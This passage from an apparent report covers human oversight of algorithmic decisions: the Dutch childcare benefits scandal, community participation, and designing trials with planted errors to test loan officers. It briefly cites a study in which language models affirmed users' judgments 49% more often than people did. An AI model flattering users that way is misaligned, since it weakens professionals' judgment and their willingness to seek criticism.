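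Parents then had 24 months to repay, which in this example means €800 a month. They could ask for a plan based on what they could afford, unless the office decided that they had acted with malice or gross negligence. The office applied this label by default to supposed fraudsters who owed more than €3,000. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, reported in its *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) that the office applied the label to some 25,000 to 35,000 people between 2012 and 2019, without justification in 94% of cases. That figure includes cases where officials had not properly recorded a reason or told the parents what it was, so it shows that the office could rarely defend the label, not that 94% of the parents were innocent.

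The harm came from what the office did after a civil servant reported a missing signature. The civil servant was usually right and might have scored well on a test with planted errors, so better reviewers would not have solved the problem. In 2013 a government project proposal stated that most childminder agencies had inaccurate contracts or timesheets. A strict check of almost any parent would therefore have found an error. Parents could have explained that such errors were ordinary mix-ups, but nobody had asked them about the rule.

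### Why the parents' complaints failed

Parents had a formal right to object to the tax office and then go to court. But the office often did not state in its letters which document was missing, so parents did not know what to argue. The Venice Commission found that they could complain only through a telephone call centre. Some waited two years for an answer. The House of Representatives inquiry found that the office did not handle objections independently of the person who had made the first decision.

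Some parents won in the lower courts, but the tax office appealed, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, sided with it until October 2019. The law did not clearly require the court's strict reading. In 2009 the state's own lawyer had recommended judging each case individually, though the lawyer also said the stricter reading could be argued. Parents could get a hearing from several people in turn, but all of them eventually had to apply the same rule.

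Human involvement also weakened the parents' right to an explanation. As Amnesty International points out, the EU's right to meaningful information about an algorithm's logic covered only fully automated decisions. Parents whom the system had approved automatically could claim it, but those whom it had flagged could not, because a civil servant had looked at their files. (The later SCHUFA ruling on credit scores may have narrowed this gap.)

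The parents' lawyer, González Pérez, won a ruling in the CAF 11 case in March 2017. That month Palmen, an adviser inside the tax office, wrote a memo calling the office's conduct reprehensible and recommending compensation. Palmen had the knowledge and the right intentions but not the power, and the managers asked the parents for more documents instead of acting on the recommendation. González Pérez broke off the talks and went to Pieter Omtzigt, a member of parliament.

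The National Ombudsman published a critical report that August, but ministers treated its findings as a problem with one old case. DutchNews.nl's *Renske Leijten* (2020) credits the broadcaster RTL Nieuws and the newspaper Trouw with first exposing the scandal in 2018, and DutchNews.nl (2021) credits Omtzigt and Leijten, another member of parliament, with revealing its scale. In October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position. The data protection authority did not establish the role of citizenship in the model until July 2020, and the government resigned the following January.

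The Venice Commission (2021) concluded in a media release that the rule-of-law mechanisms did eventually work. From the parents' point of view that is generous, since some had written to a minister as early as December 2013. One of them, Janet Ramesar, had become a city councillor by 2024 and had "still barely started with the financial redress", according to *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (DutchNews.nl, 2024). A progress report on the first half of 2026, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (1848.nl, 2026), shows that the state is still settling claims for additional damage. In November 2026 a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is also liable for harm to an affected parent's children. Three members of parliament have raised the ruling with the government in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti,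 2026).

### Harms outside the designers' categories

An auditor would think to compare the groups that the Dutch parents belonged to, but an auditor who uses categories from another country may not compare the right groups. *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), by Sambasivan and colleagues, drew on 36 interviews with researchers and activists who work with marginalised communities in India. It argues that the usual fairness tests take their groups from the West, particularly from American debates about race and gender. A lender in India could pass such a test and still refuse Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, more often than others with the same repayment record. This could happen even if the lender's system had no caste field, because surnames and neighbourhoods often reveal caste.

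Adding caste to the test would help only if the data were sound. In one example from the paper, the mostly middle-class users of safety apps marked Dalit and Muslim areas as unsafe, which could bring more police patrols there. An overseer who compared the map with the users' reports would find that they matched, but people living in those areas would know what was wrong with the reports. Sambasivan and colleagues therefore warn that adapting fairness tests to India may be window dressing unless the communities concerned gain some power over the systems. The interviews can identify such harms but do not measure how common they are. Participants in expert workshops described in the University of Virginia's *Charting a safer path for AI* also want communities to define what counts as harm.

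Some Indigenous groups go further and claim authority over the data itself. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked speakers of the Māori language to read phrases aloud. In ten days about 2,500 people recorded about 300 hours of speech, which the broadcaster used to build its own speech recognition. It declined to sell the recordings to outside companies, and its licence allows only uses that benefit Māori. In effect, the broadcaster can veto a proposed use without having to persuade an outside reviewer that it would be harmful.

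The veto works because Te Hiku Media holds the recordings and has engineers who can use them. It does not cover material that other people hold. OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper, released in 2022, partly on Māori audio collected from the internet. Most people assessed by a bank or tax office are in an even weaker position, because the institution already has their data and they cannot easily take it elsewhere.

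### Whether participation changes anything

Evidence that participation improves systems is thin, and the best examples are small. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee and colleagues worked with an American charity that sends surplus food to local organisations. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each helped build a model of their own priorities, such as how to weigh a recipient's poverty against the driving distance. An algorithm then counted each model's output as a vote on where a donation should go. By the researchers' measures, this distributed food more fairly than the staff had. But the study compared the algorithm with the staff's earlier choices, so some of the improvement may have come from applying any consistent rule. The result also may not carry over to settings where interests conflict, such as lending, because everyone involved here wanted the charity to succeed, whereas a lender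 and the people it refuses don't share a goal.

Amsterdam's experience was less encouraging. After the childcare scandal, the city tried to build a fair system, Smart Check, for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. It left out nationality and consulted a council that included benefit recipients and their advocates. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), the council objected, but the city ran a pilot in 2023 anyway. In the pilot, the system was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate, and it wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. The city abandoned Smart Check because of these results, not because of the council's objections, so the case doesn't show that consultation had any effect.

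Rotterdam did not invite outsiders to examine its welfare risk model, so journalists at Lighthouse Reports needed public records requests and months of negotiation to obtain it. Their experiment on the model showed that it systematically cast suspicion on vulnerable groups. A single welfare recipient could hardly have shown this, because seeing such a pattern takes many cases.

In the Dutch childcare case, complaints eventually changed the rules. From December 2019 the tax office reduced allowances in proportion to the costs parents had actually paid. But this took a lawyer, journalists, an ombudsman and members of parliament, so the case is little evidence of what complaints can do without such allies. The experiments in which members of the public helped write or review a model's principles also led to changes, although the companies chose what to adopt.

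None of this is a controlled test. To run one, the bank could invite borrowers to help revise the refusal letter at half its branches, chosen at random, and keep the current letter at the others. It could then compare how many customers at each branch correct a wrong figure, and how many of those corrections reverse a refusal.

### Banks's relational account

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships between people than on what one person does to one system, which is the focus of most of the arrangements above. Banks builds on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology and policing comes from networks of interaction rather than a fixed stock of individual knowledge. If that is right, a bank can't get good oversight just by hiring a skilled officer, because the officer's skill depends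 partly on who they talk to.

Three kinds of relationship matter in this account, including the one between professionals who use a system. A confident-looking score may discourage an officer from asking a colleague for a second opinion, and a chatbot may make this worse. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgments 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so. Banks expects professionals to tolerate less criticism and become more isolated over time.

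Professionals also need to work with developers, for example by helping to select data and monitor the model. An officer who can phone the person maintaining the income feed is more likely to get the outdated figures fixed than one who fills in a form. The third relationship is between professionals and the people they decide about. Faas and colleagues similarly recommend, based on research on job design, that overseers be able to see and improve the effect of their work on others.

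The Dutch case fits the account well. The civil servants dealt with parents as files, the parents reached the office through a call centre, and neither could ask the other a simple question about a signature. But Banks offers a theory without testing it. The 49% figure comes from general use of chatbots, so it does not show that loan officers stop consulting each other. The bank could check by counting how often officers ask for a second opinion before and after it introduces a system.

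Closer relationships can also bias decisions. An officer who meets the carpenter learns about the empty months, but may also grant a bad loan because the carpenter is likeable, or refuse a good one because of an accent. Even a sympathetic officer still makes the decision, so better relationships can give affected people a hearing but no power if the officer disagrees.

### Who speaks, who understands and who decides

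People affected by the same system often disagree. González Pérez told the Dutch inquiry that 40 clients still did not accept a committee's decision about fair compensation. It can also be unclear who belongs to the group. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that, according to an investigation by the newspaper NRC, the finance ministry compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims. Anyone who claims to speak for "the parents" can therefore be challenged.

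A bank can reduce the problem by drawing panel members by lot from people it has refused, paying them, replacing them regularly and publishing minority views. Such a panel would still miss people who never applied because they expected a refusal, so the bank would also need to consult organisations that work with them. No selection will satisfy everyone, but the credit committee that now sets the cut-off represents borrowers even less well, and critics seldom question whom it represents.

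A second objection is that ordinary people don't understand algorithms, but many questions don't require them to. The Dutch parents could have explained what was wrong with the "all or nothing" rule without knowing that a model existed. However, it took a regulator to discover that citizenship raised their scores. The parents could not have learned this from their own letters, and neither could a panel of parents without access to the model. Amnesty International therefore wants an oversight body with technical and legal expertise, full access to the system and the power to impose penalties. The body would also hear complaints and regularly consult the affected communities, so the same people would not have to understand both the model and its effects on families.

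The charge that organisations use consultation as cover is harder to answer. A bank can hold meetings with borrowers, change nothing and still say that it involved them. One safeguard is to consult before buying the system, while the bank can still decide against it. Another is to publish each recommendation with the bank's reply and any change that followed. These measures expose an empty consultation, but preventing one requires some binding power, such as a right to suspend the system until an independent body has reviewed a complaint.

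One problem with a full veto is that the people who hold it may not be the only ones affected. Borrowers could block a stricter cut-off that would have spared other borrowers debts they could not repay, and benefit recipients could block checks that taxpayers reasonably expect. A right to suspend is easier to defend in such cases, provided the suspension has a time limit and someone other than the bank decides what happens next. For individual complaints, the Venice Commission recommends something much more modest: a simple, informal procedure and a duty on the authority to tell people how to use it. A Dutch parent with a missing signature might have needed little more than this, if the person handling the complaint had been free to accept a new one.

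## Testing an oversight arrangement before relying on it

Borrowers can tell a bank that a month without income is a weak warning sign for a builder. The bank can find out whether its loan officers use that knowledge only by giving them files of creditworthy builders whom the scoring system refused and counting how often they overturn the refusal.

Trials of this kind are expensive. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) note in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* that such trials require people trained in running experiments, and that results from one workplace may not hold in another. They suggest combining checklists with experiments, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. A checklist is an easy way to rule out an arrangement, such as one in which officers have no permission to override the system, but it is a poor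 reason to approve one.

### Documenting the arrangement

Gaube and colleagues offer a template for describing an oversight arrangement, covering the work the AI does (the task layer), the people and tools used to oversee it (the oversight layer), and the process they follow. The table applies the template to the loan officer and lists what a trial would have to find out or reproduce. The bank would complete the oversight and process rows again for the analyst and the compliance officer.

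| Part of the template | The bank's entry | What the trial needs |
|---|---|---|
| Task: goal and risks | Decide on loans without refusing people who would repay or lending to people who cannot | How much worse one mistake is than the other |
| Task: AI system | Recommends a decision, and fails on old or irregular income | Its error rate without an overseer |
| Task: people | Officers confirm or reject the recommendation | Their error rate without the system |
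| Task: organisation | Lending rules and a target of 50 files a day | The same rules and target |
| Oversight: task | Catch wrong recommendations and leave right ones alone | Both rates, counted separately |
| Oversight: technology | A warning on income figures older than six months | Some files where the warning fails |
| Oversight: personnel | Trained officers with power to override | Officers from the ordinary rota |
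| Oversight: organisation | Officers report faults to an analyst | Whether the analyst replies |
| Process: monitor | Officers read every file | Time spent and documents opened |
| Process: assess risk | Officers compare the score with the documents | Their reasons, in a few words |
| Process: decide | Override if the documents contradict the score | Whether officers apply the rule alike |
| Process: intervene | Grant the loan and report the fault | Whether the override takes effect |

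Gaube and colleagues tried the template on four uses of AI, including a system that scores recorded job interviews. When they filled it in for hiring, they saw that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. But their completed hiring example tells overseers to intervene at their own discretion, which gives a tester no standard for judging whether they acted correctly. The bank's rule about contradictory documents is narrower, so a tester can tell whether an officer followed it. The template is useful for finding such gaps, though Gaube and colleagues have not tested whether it leads overseers to catch more errors.

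*Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on the seminar behind the framework, adds other things to measure, including cost, the overseers' mental workload and how long it takes to resolve a problem. An arrangement that catches most errors in the trial may be too slow or tiring to keep up.

### Recruiting overseers and planting errors

The bank should choose officers for the test at random from its rota, including part-timers and recent hires, because volunteers are likely to be more motivated than their colleagues. The officers tested should work in their usual language, with their usual number of files and interruptions. If the Jakarta officers normally read files in Indonesian, a test in English would partly measure how well they read English.

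To plant an error, the bank needs a file for which it knows the right decision. It can take the file of a repaid loan, replace the income figure with the previous year's, and use the file if the system now recommends refusal. An experienced lender should confirm that the loan was sound, since some reckless loans get repaid by luck. The bank also needs files where the system wrongly recommends granting a loan.

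Some of the planted errors should come from people the system affects. In a talk at the seminar, Motahhare Eslami described how users find harms that formal audits often miss. The bank's borrowers might suggest the case of the builder with three empty months. In the interview system, transcripts are worse when the sound is poor and the applicant's first language is not English, and this can lower the applicant's score. A test of that system should include good candidates it scored low for this reason.

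Wrongful rejections matter especially in hiring. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) describes processes in which a manager weighs up a successful candidate's responses but rejects a low scorer with a click. A test that planted only candidates the AI system had scored too high would test the manager on the files that already get the most attention.

Fairness is harder to test because people disagree about what it requires. One way to avoid that dispute is to plant pairs of files that are identical except for a surname or neighbourhood, and give the files in each pair to different officers. No single decision proves discrimination, but a difference in outcomes over many pairs shows that the surname or neighbourhood affected the decisions.

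Planted errors also have to look real. Many airports use threat image projection, which adds pictures of guns or bombs to X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether screeners notice. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated such images from one European airport, where staff caught 88% of them. The screeners judged that 34% of the images looked artificial or showed an implausible scenario. Other screeners had mentioned a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. A loan file whose income figure was changed in one document but not in the others might be just as easy to spot, so the bank should copy errors its system has made.

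No planted file should harm a customer. The bank can give the applicants invented names and block the files before any letter goes out or any money moves. If it plants errors in real applications instead, it has to correct them before the decision takes effect.

### Three comparisons and a pass mark

The trial should compare the system alone, officers alone, and officers with the system. The bank can run the system alone on all the files. Each officer then decides some files with a score and some without, in random order, so that differences between officers don't distort the comparison. If officers alone do as well as officers with the system, the bank has little reason to buy it. If the system alone does better than both, the officers are making its decisions worse.

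Overall accuracy in the trial can be misleading, because planting errors makes the system look worse than it is. Suppose half the files in a trial contain a wrong recommendation. Officers who catch 60% of the errors and overturn 4% of the right answers would raise accuracy from 50% to 78%. At the system's real error rate of 5%, the same officers would add more errors than they fixed, as in the earlier Jakarta example. The bank therefore has to combine the two rates from the trial with the error rate in ordinary work.

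The bank should set the pass mark before anyone sees the results. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that, in hindsight, an organisation can defend almost any oversight arrangement as the best possible. The ICO's *Human review*, a guide for organisations that use AI, asks for a written test plan that states the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance. No regulator can supply these numbers for every case, and the lawyers at the seminar concluded that any threshold for sufficient oversight involves a value judgment.

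A reasonable minimum is that officers prevent more harm than they cause. In the earlier example, where 5% of the system's answers are wrong and officers overturn 3% of the right ones, officers have to catch more than 57% of the wrong ones. The bank could also set a minimum for each site and for each harm that borrowers named. Borrowers should have a say in how the bank weighs a wrongful refusal against a bad loan, because that weighting changes the share of errors officers must catch.

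### How many errors and how many overseers

If an officer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, or 70%, their true catch rate, meaning the share they would catch over a very long run of similar files, could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The lower end is the lowest true rate at which 14 catches would not be surprising. At 48%, an officer would catch 9.6 of 20 errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. Fourteen is almost two standard deviations above that average, which is the conventional limit for a 95% confidence interval. The upper end is the highest true rate at which catching only 14 would not be surprising.

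This officer's score of 70% is above the 57% pass mark, but the range around it extends below the mark. If a group of officers caught 56 of 80 errors, the score would still be 70%, but the range would narrow to about 59% to 79%, provided the results for each error were independent. If a bank requires the lower end of the range to be above the pass mark, it can't pass simply by running a tiny trial.

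Estimating the rate of detrimental overrides takes even more files. If officers overturn nine of 300 right recommendations, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 5.6%. When the system is wrong in 5% of cases, the break-even catch rate is nineteen times the rate of detrimental overrides, so it could be as low as 30% or above 100%, which would make breaking even impossible. With 90 of 3,000 right recommendations overturned, the range for the break-even rate narrows to about 46% to 70%. Officers see plenty of right recommendations in ordinary work. The bank can ask experienced lenders to judge every file on which an officer overrode the system, along with a sample of those on which the officer agreed, without telling them what the system recommended.

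Comparing two sites takes more people than most managers would guess. Suppose the bank wants to be able to tell a 60% catch rate in Munich from 45% in Jakarta. The number of planted errors each site needs is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.60 − 0.45)² ≈ 170.

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, a 5% chance of finding a difference when the sites are equal. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. The middle bracket measures how much catches vary by luck. The last term is the gap squared, so detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many errors.

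That calculation assumes the 170 answers are unrelated. If each officer handles ten planted errors, the answers are related, because a careful officer tends to catch most of them and a hurried one tends to miss most. Statisticians express this as a correlation within each person. At catch rates near 50%, a correlation of 0.1 means that officers' true rates have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. The bank must then multiply 170 by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, which gives 323 errors, or about 33 officers at each site.

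| Planted errors per officer | Officers needed per site | Planted errors per site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 170 |
| 5 | 48 | 240 |
| 10 | 33 | 330 |
| 20 | 25 | 500 |
| 40 | 21 | 840 |

Giving each officer more errors helps less and less. With a correlation of 0.1, a site with 17 officers or fewer could never reach the target, however many files they checked. The 0.1 is a guess that the bank should check in a pilot, because at 0.2 each site would need 48 officers with ten errors each. A bank with small branches has to group them or settle for detecting larger gaps, such as 60% versus 30%, for which eight officers per site with ten errors each are enough.

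### Rare errors and people who know they are being tested

An officer may do well in a test full of errors and then miss the same errors at work, where errors are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported recognising a planted case. They missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a single session of about three hours, they missed 12% on average.

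The two conditions differed in more than how common cancer was. In the session, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less motivated, though three hours without other duties may also have helped them concentrate. Laboratory experiments suggest that rarity matters by itself. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared half the time, 16% when they appeared one time in ten and 30% when they appeared one time in a hundred. Both a high error rate and a special session could make the bank's officers look better than they are, so the exact cause matters less to the bank than the direction of the bias.

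The remedy is to plant errors slowly in ordinary work. If an officer handles 50 files a day and one in a hundred contains a planted error, the officer will receive ten planted errors over 20 working days. The bank should tell officers that some files will be tests and what it will do with the results, but not which files or when.

Whoever runs the trial should also hold back the answers until it is over, because feedback changes how people work. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 290 people who looked for cancerous blood cells on a labelling app. In the images shown without feedback, 20% of the cells were cancerous. When the researchers raised the share from 20% to 50% in the images with feedback, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the images without feedback but raised more false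 alarms.

Airports plant threats partly to produce this effect, and the EDPS (2025) recommends their system as a model for keeping AI overseers alert. But if a bank plants many errors during the trial and none afterwards, it will have tested its officers when they were more alert than they will be in normal work. The bank could keep planting errors at the same rate permanently, but this would lead to more detrimental overrides. In one simulated breast screening experiment in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planting extra targets helped people find more tumours but nearly tripled the false alarm rate, to 20%.

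### Comparing sites fairly

An average can hide a site where oversight has failed. If four branches each catch 65% of errors and a fifth catches 25%, the average is 57%, but customers of the fifth branch have very little protection. An average across different kinds of error can also hide a kind that the branches rarely catch.

Small samples can also make a normal branch look bad. If 20 branches each handle ten planted errors and all have a true catch rate of 60%, about one branch will catch three or fewer by chance. The bank should therefore retest a low-scoring branch with new errors before drawing conclusions about its staff. If mistakes there could do serious harm, the bank should limit the branch's use of the system in the meantime.

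Differences in experience may explain a gap between sites that managers might attribute to national culture. Suppose officers in Munich catch 60% of errors and those in Jakarta catch 45%. At both sites, experienced officers catch 65% and new ones 40%, but 80% of the Munich officers are experienced, compared with 20% in Jakarta. Experience then explains the whole gap, and the useful response is to train the new officers in both cities.

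The bank can discover this only if it records each officer's experience, training, caseload and language of work. Even then, only about seven of the 33 officers in Munich would be new, too few to compare precisely with new officers in Jakarta. An experiment is better where the bank controls the suspected cause. For example, it can randomly give half the officers at each site a lighter caseload and see whether the gap shrinks. Both sites should use the same planted errors, with translations that a second person has checked.

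A gap that remains after all this would not prove a cultural difference, because the bank may have overlooked another cause, such as a local manager who punishes overrides. To attribute the gap to culture, the bank would need to propose a specific explanation, such as reluctance to contradict head office, and test it. It could tell some officers that head office chose the system and others that the system is still being tested, then check whether the first group overrides it less and whether this effect is larger in Jakarta.

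### What to do when an arrangement fails

Time stamps and officers' notes can show at which step the oversight broke down.

| What officers did | Likely problem | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Never opened the income documents | Too little time or attention | Smaller caseload, with the date beside the score |
| Opened them and saw no problem | Missing knowledge | Practice on that kind of error |
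| Noted a doubt but confirmed the refusal | No authority, or fear | Written power to override and protection for using it |
| Caught errors but overturned many right answers | Trouble telling right from wrong outputs | A second officer who must agree to overrides |
| Missed one kind of error at every site | The system, or a case too hard to check | A repair, or decisions without the score for those cases |

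At many European airports, screeners who miss too many planted threats must take more training and pass a test before they return to work. This makes sense when one screener does much worse than the others. If most screeners fail, the fault is in the job, and retraining individuals doesn't address it.

Second readers help only if the bank chooses the right rule for combining their answers. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells, which made up 10% of the images. Individuals missed 51% of the cancerous cells, and a majority vote of seven missed even more, because the students shared a tendency to answer "no" and extra votes reinforced it. Letting either reader stop the decision avoids this, although it adds false alarms. The EDPS describes having the two readers work in parallel, without seeing each other's answers, so that one reader's judgment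 doesn't sway the other's.

After any change, the bank needs a new trial with new errors, because officers may remember the old ones. It should also limit the number of attempts. If a useless arrangement has a 5% chance of passing each trial by luck, it has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five.

Sometimes the right response is not to use the system. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, advises against putting a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly. A bank can also switch off part of the system, for example by having officers decide all applications from self-employed people without a score. If the system alone performs better than officers do with or without it, the bank should treat its decisions as automated and give customers the rights that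 follow. In the EU, the bank would still have to provide effective oversight once the AI Act's rules apply, perhaps by shifting effort from reviewing individual files to monitoring and appeals.

AI agents are harder to approve for use. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take, and that testing many-step behaviour thoroughly costs more than most organisations can afford. A good trial result therefore applies only to the kinds of task tested. An organisation can permit the agent to do only those tasks and test it again before adding others.

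### Repeating the trial and choosing who runs it

A passing result goes out of date because the supplier updates the model, experienced officers leave, and those who stay may lose skills they no longer practise. The EDPS checklist recommends re-evaluating oversight whenever the system changes, regularly planting anomalies and recording accuracy and speed, and periodically testing people without the system. Langer, Lazar and Baum think it is still an open question how often to repeat a full trial. Planting one error per officer per month would give a site with 33 officers about 100 results every quarter, enough to notice a collapse in performance but not a slight decline. A new model, a larger caseload or a sudden change in override rates should trigger a full trial.

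The bank also needs a way to keep lending if oversight fails later. The ICO suggests falling back to manual or partly manual work for an agreed period while developers fix the system. That is realistic only if the bank still has enough officers who can decide without a score, so the trial of officers working without the system also tests the fallback.

The supplier wants to sell the system, and the manager who chose it wants the choice to look good, so neither should run the trial alone. The EDPS recommends regular external audits that cover the people as well as the technology. An external audit can still measure the wrong thing. One found that Spanish police followed VioGén, which assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, but that figure doesn't show how many of the system's errors they caught. The auditors need access to the raw results, and should include someone who knows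 how to design experiments on people and someone who knows lending.

Small lenders may not be able to pay for this. Lenders that use the same system could share the cost of creating planted errors, then each test their own officers with them, because one lender's results are weak evidence of how officers will perform with another's caseload and managers. The auditors should give each officer their own results but give managers only group figures, unless someone's performance puts customers at risk. Borrowers who helped choose the errors should see how many the officers caught, and whether those included the ones the borrowers suggested.
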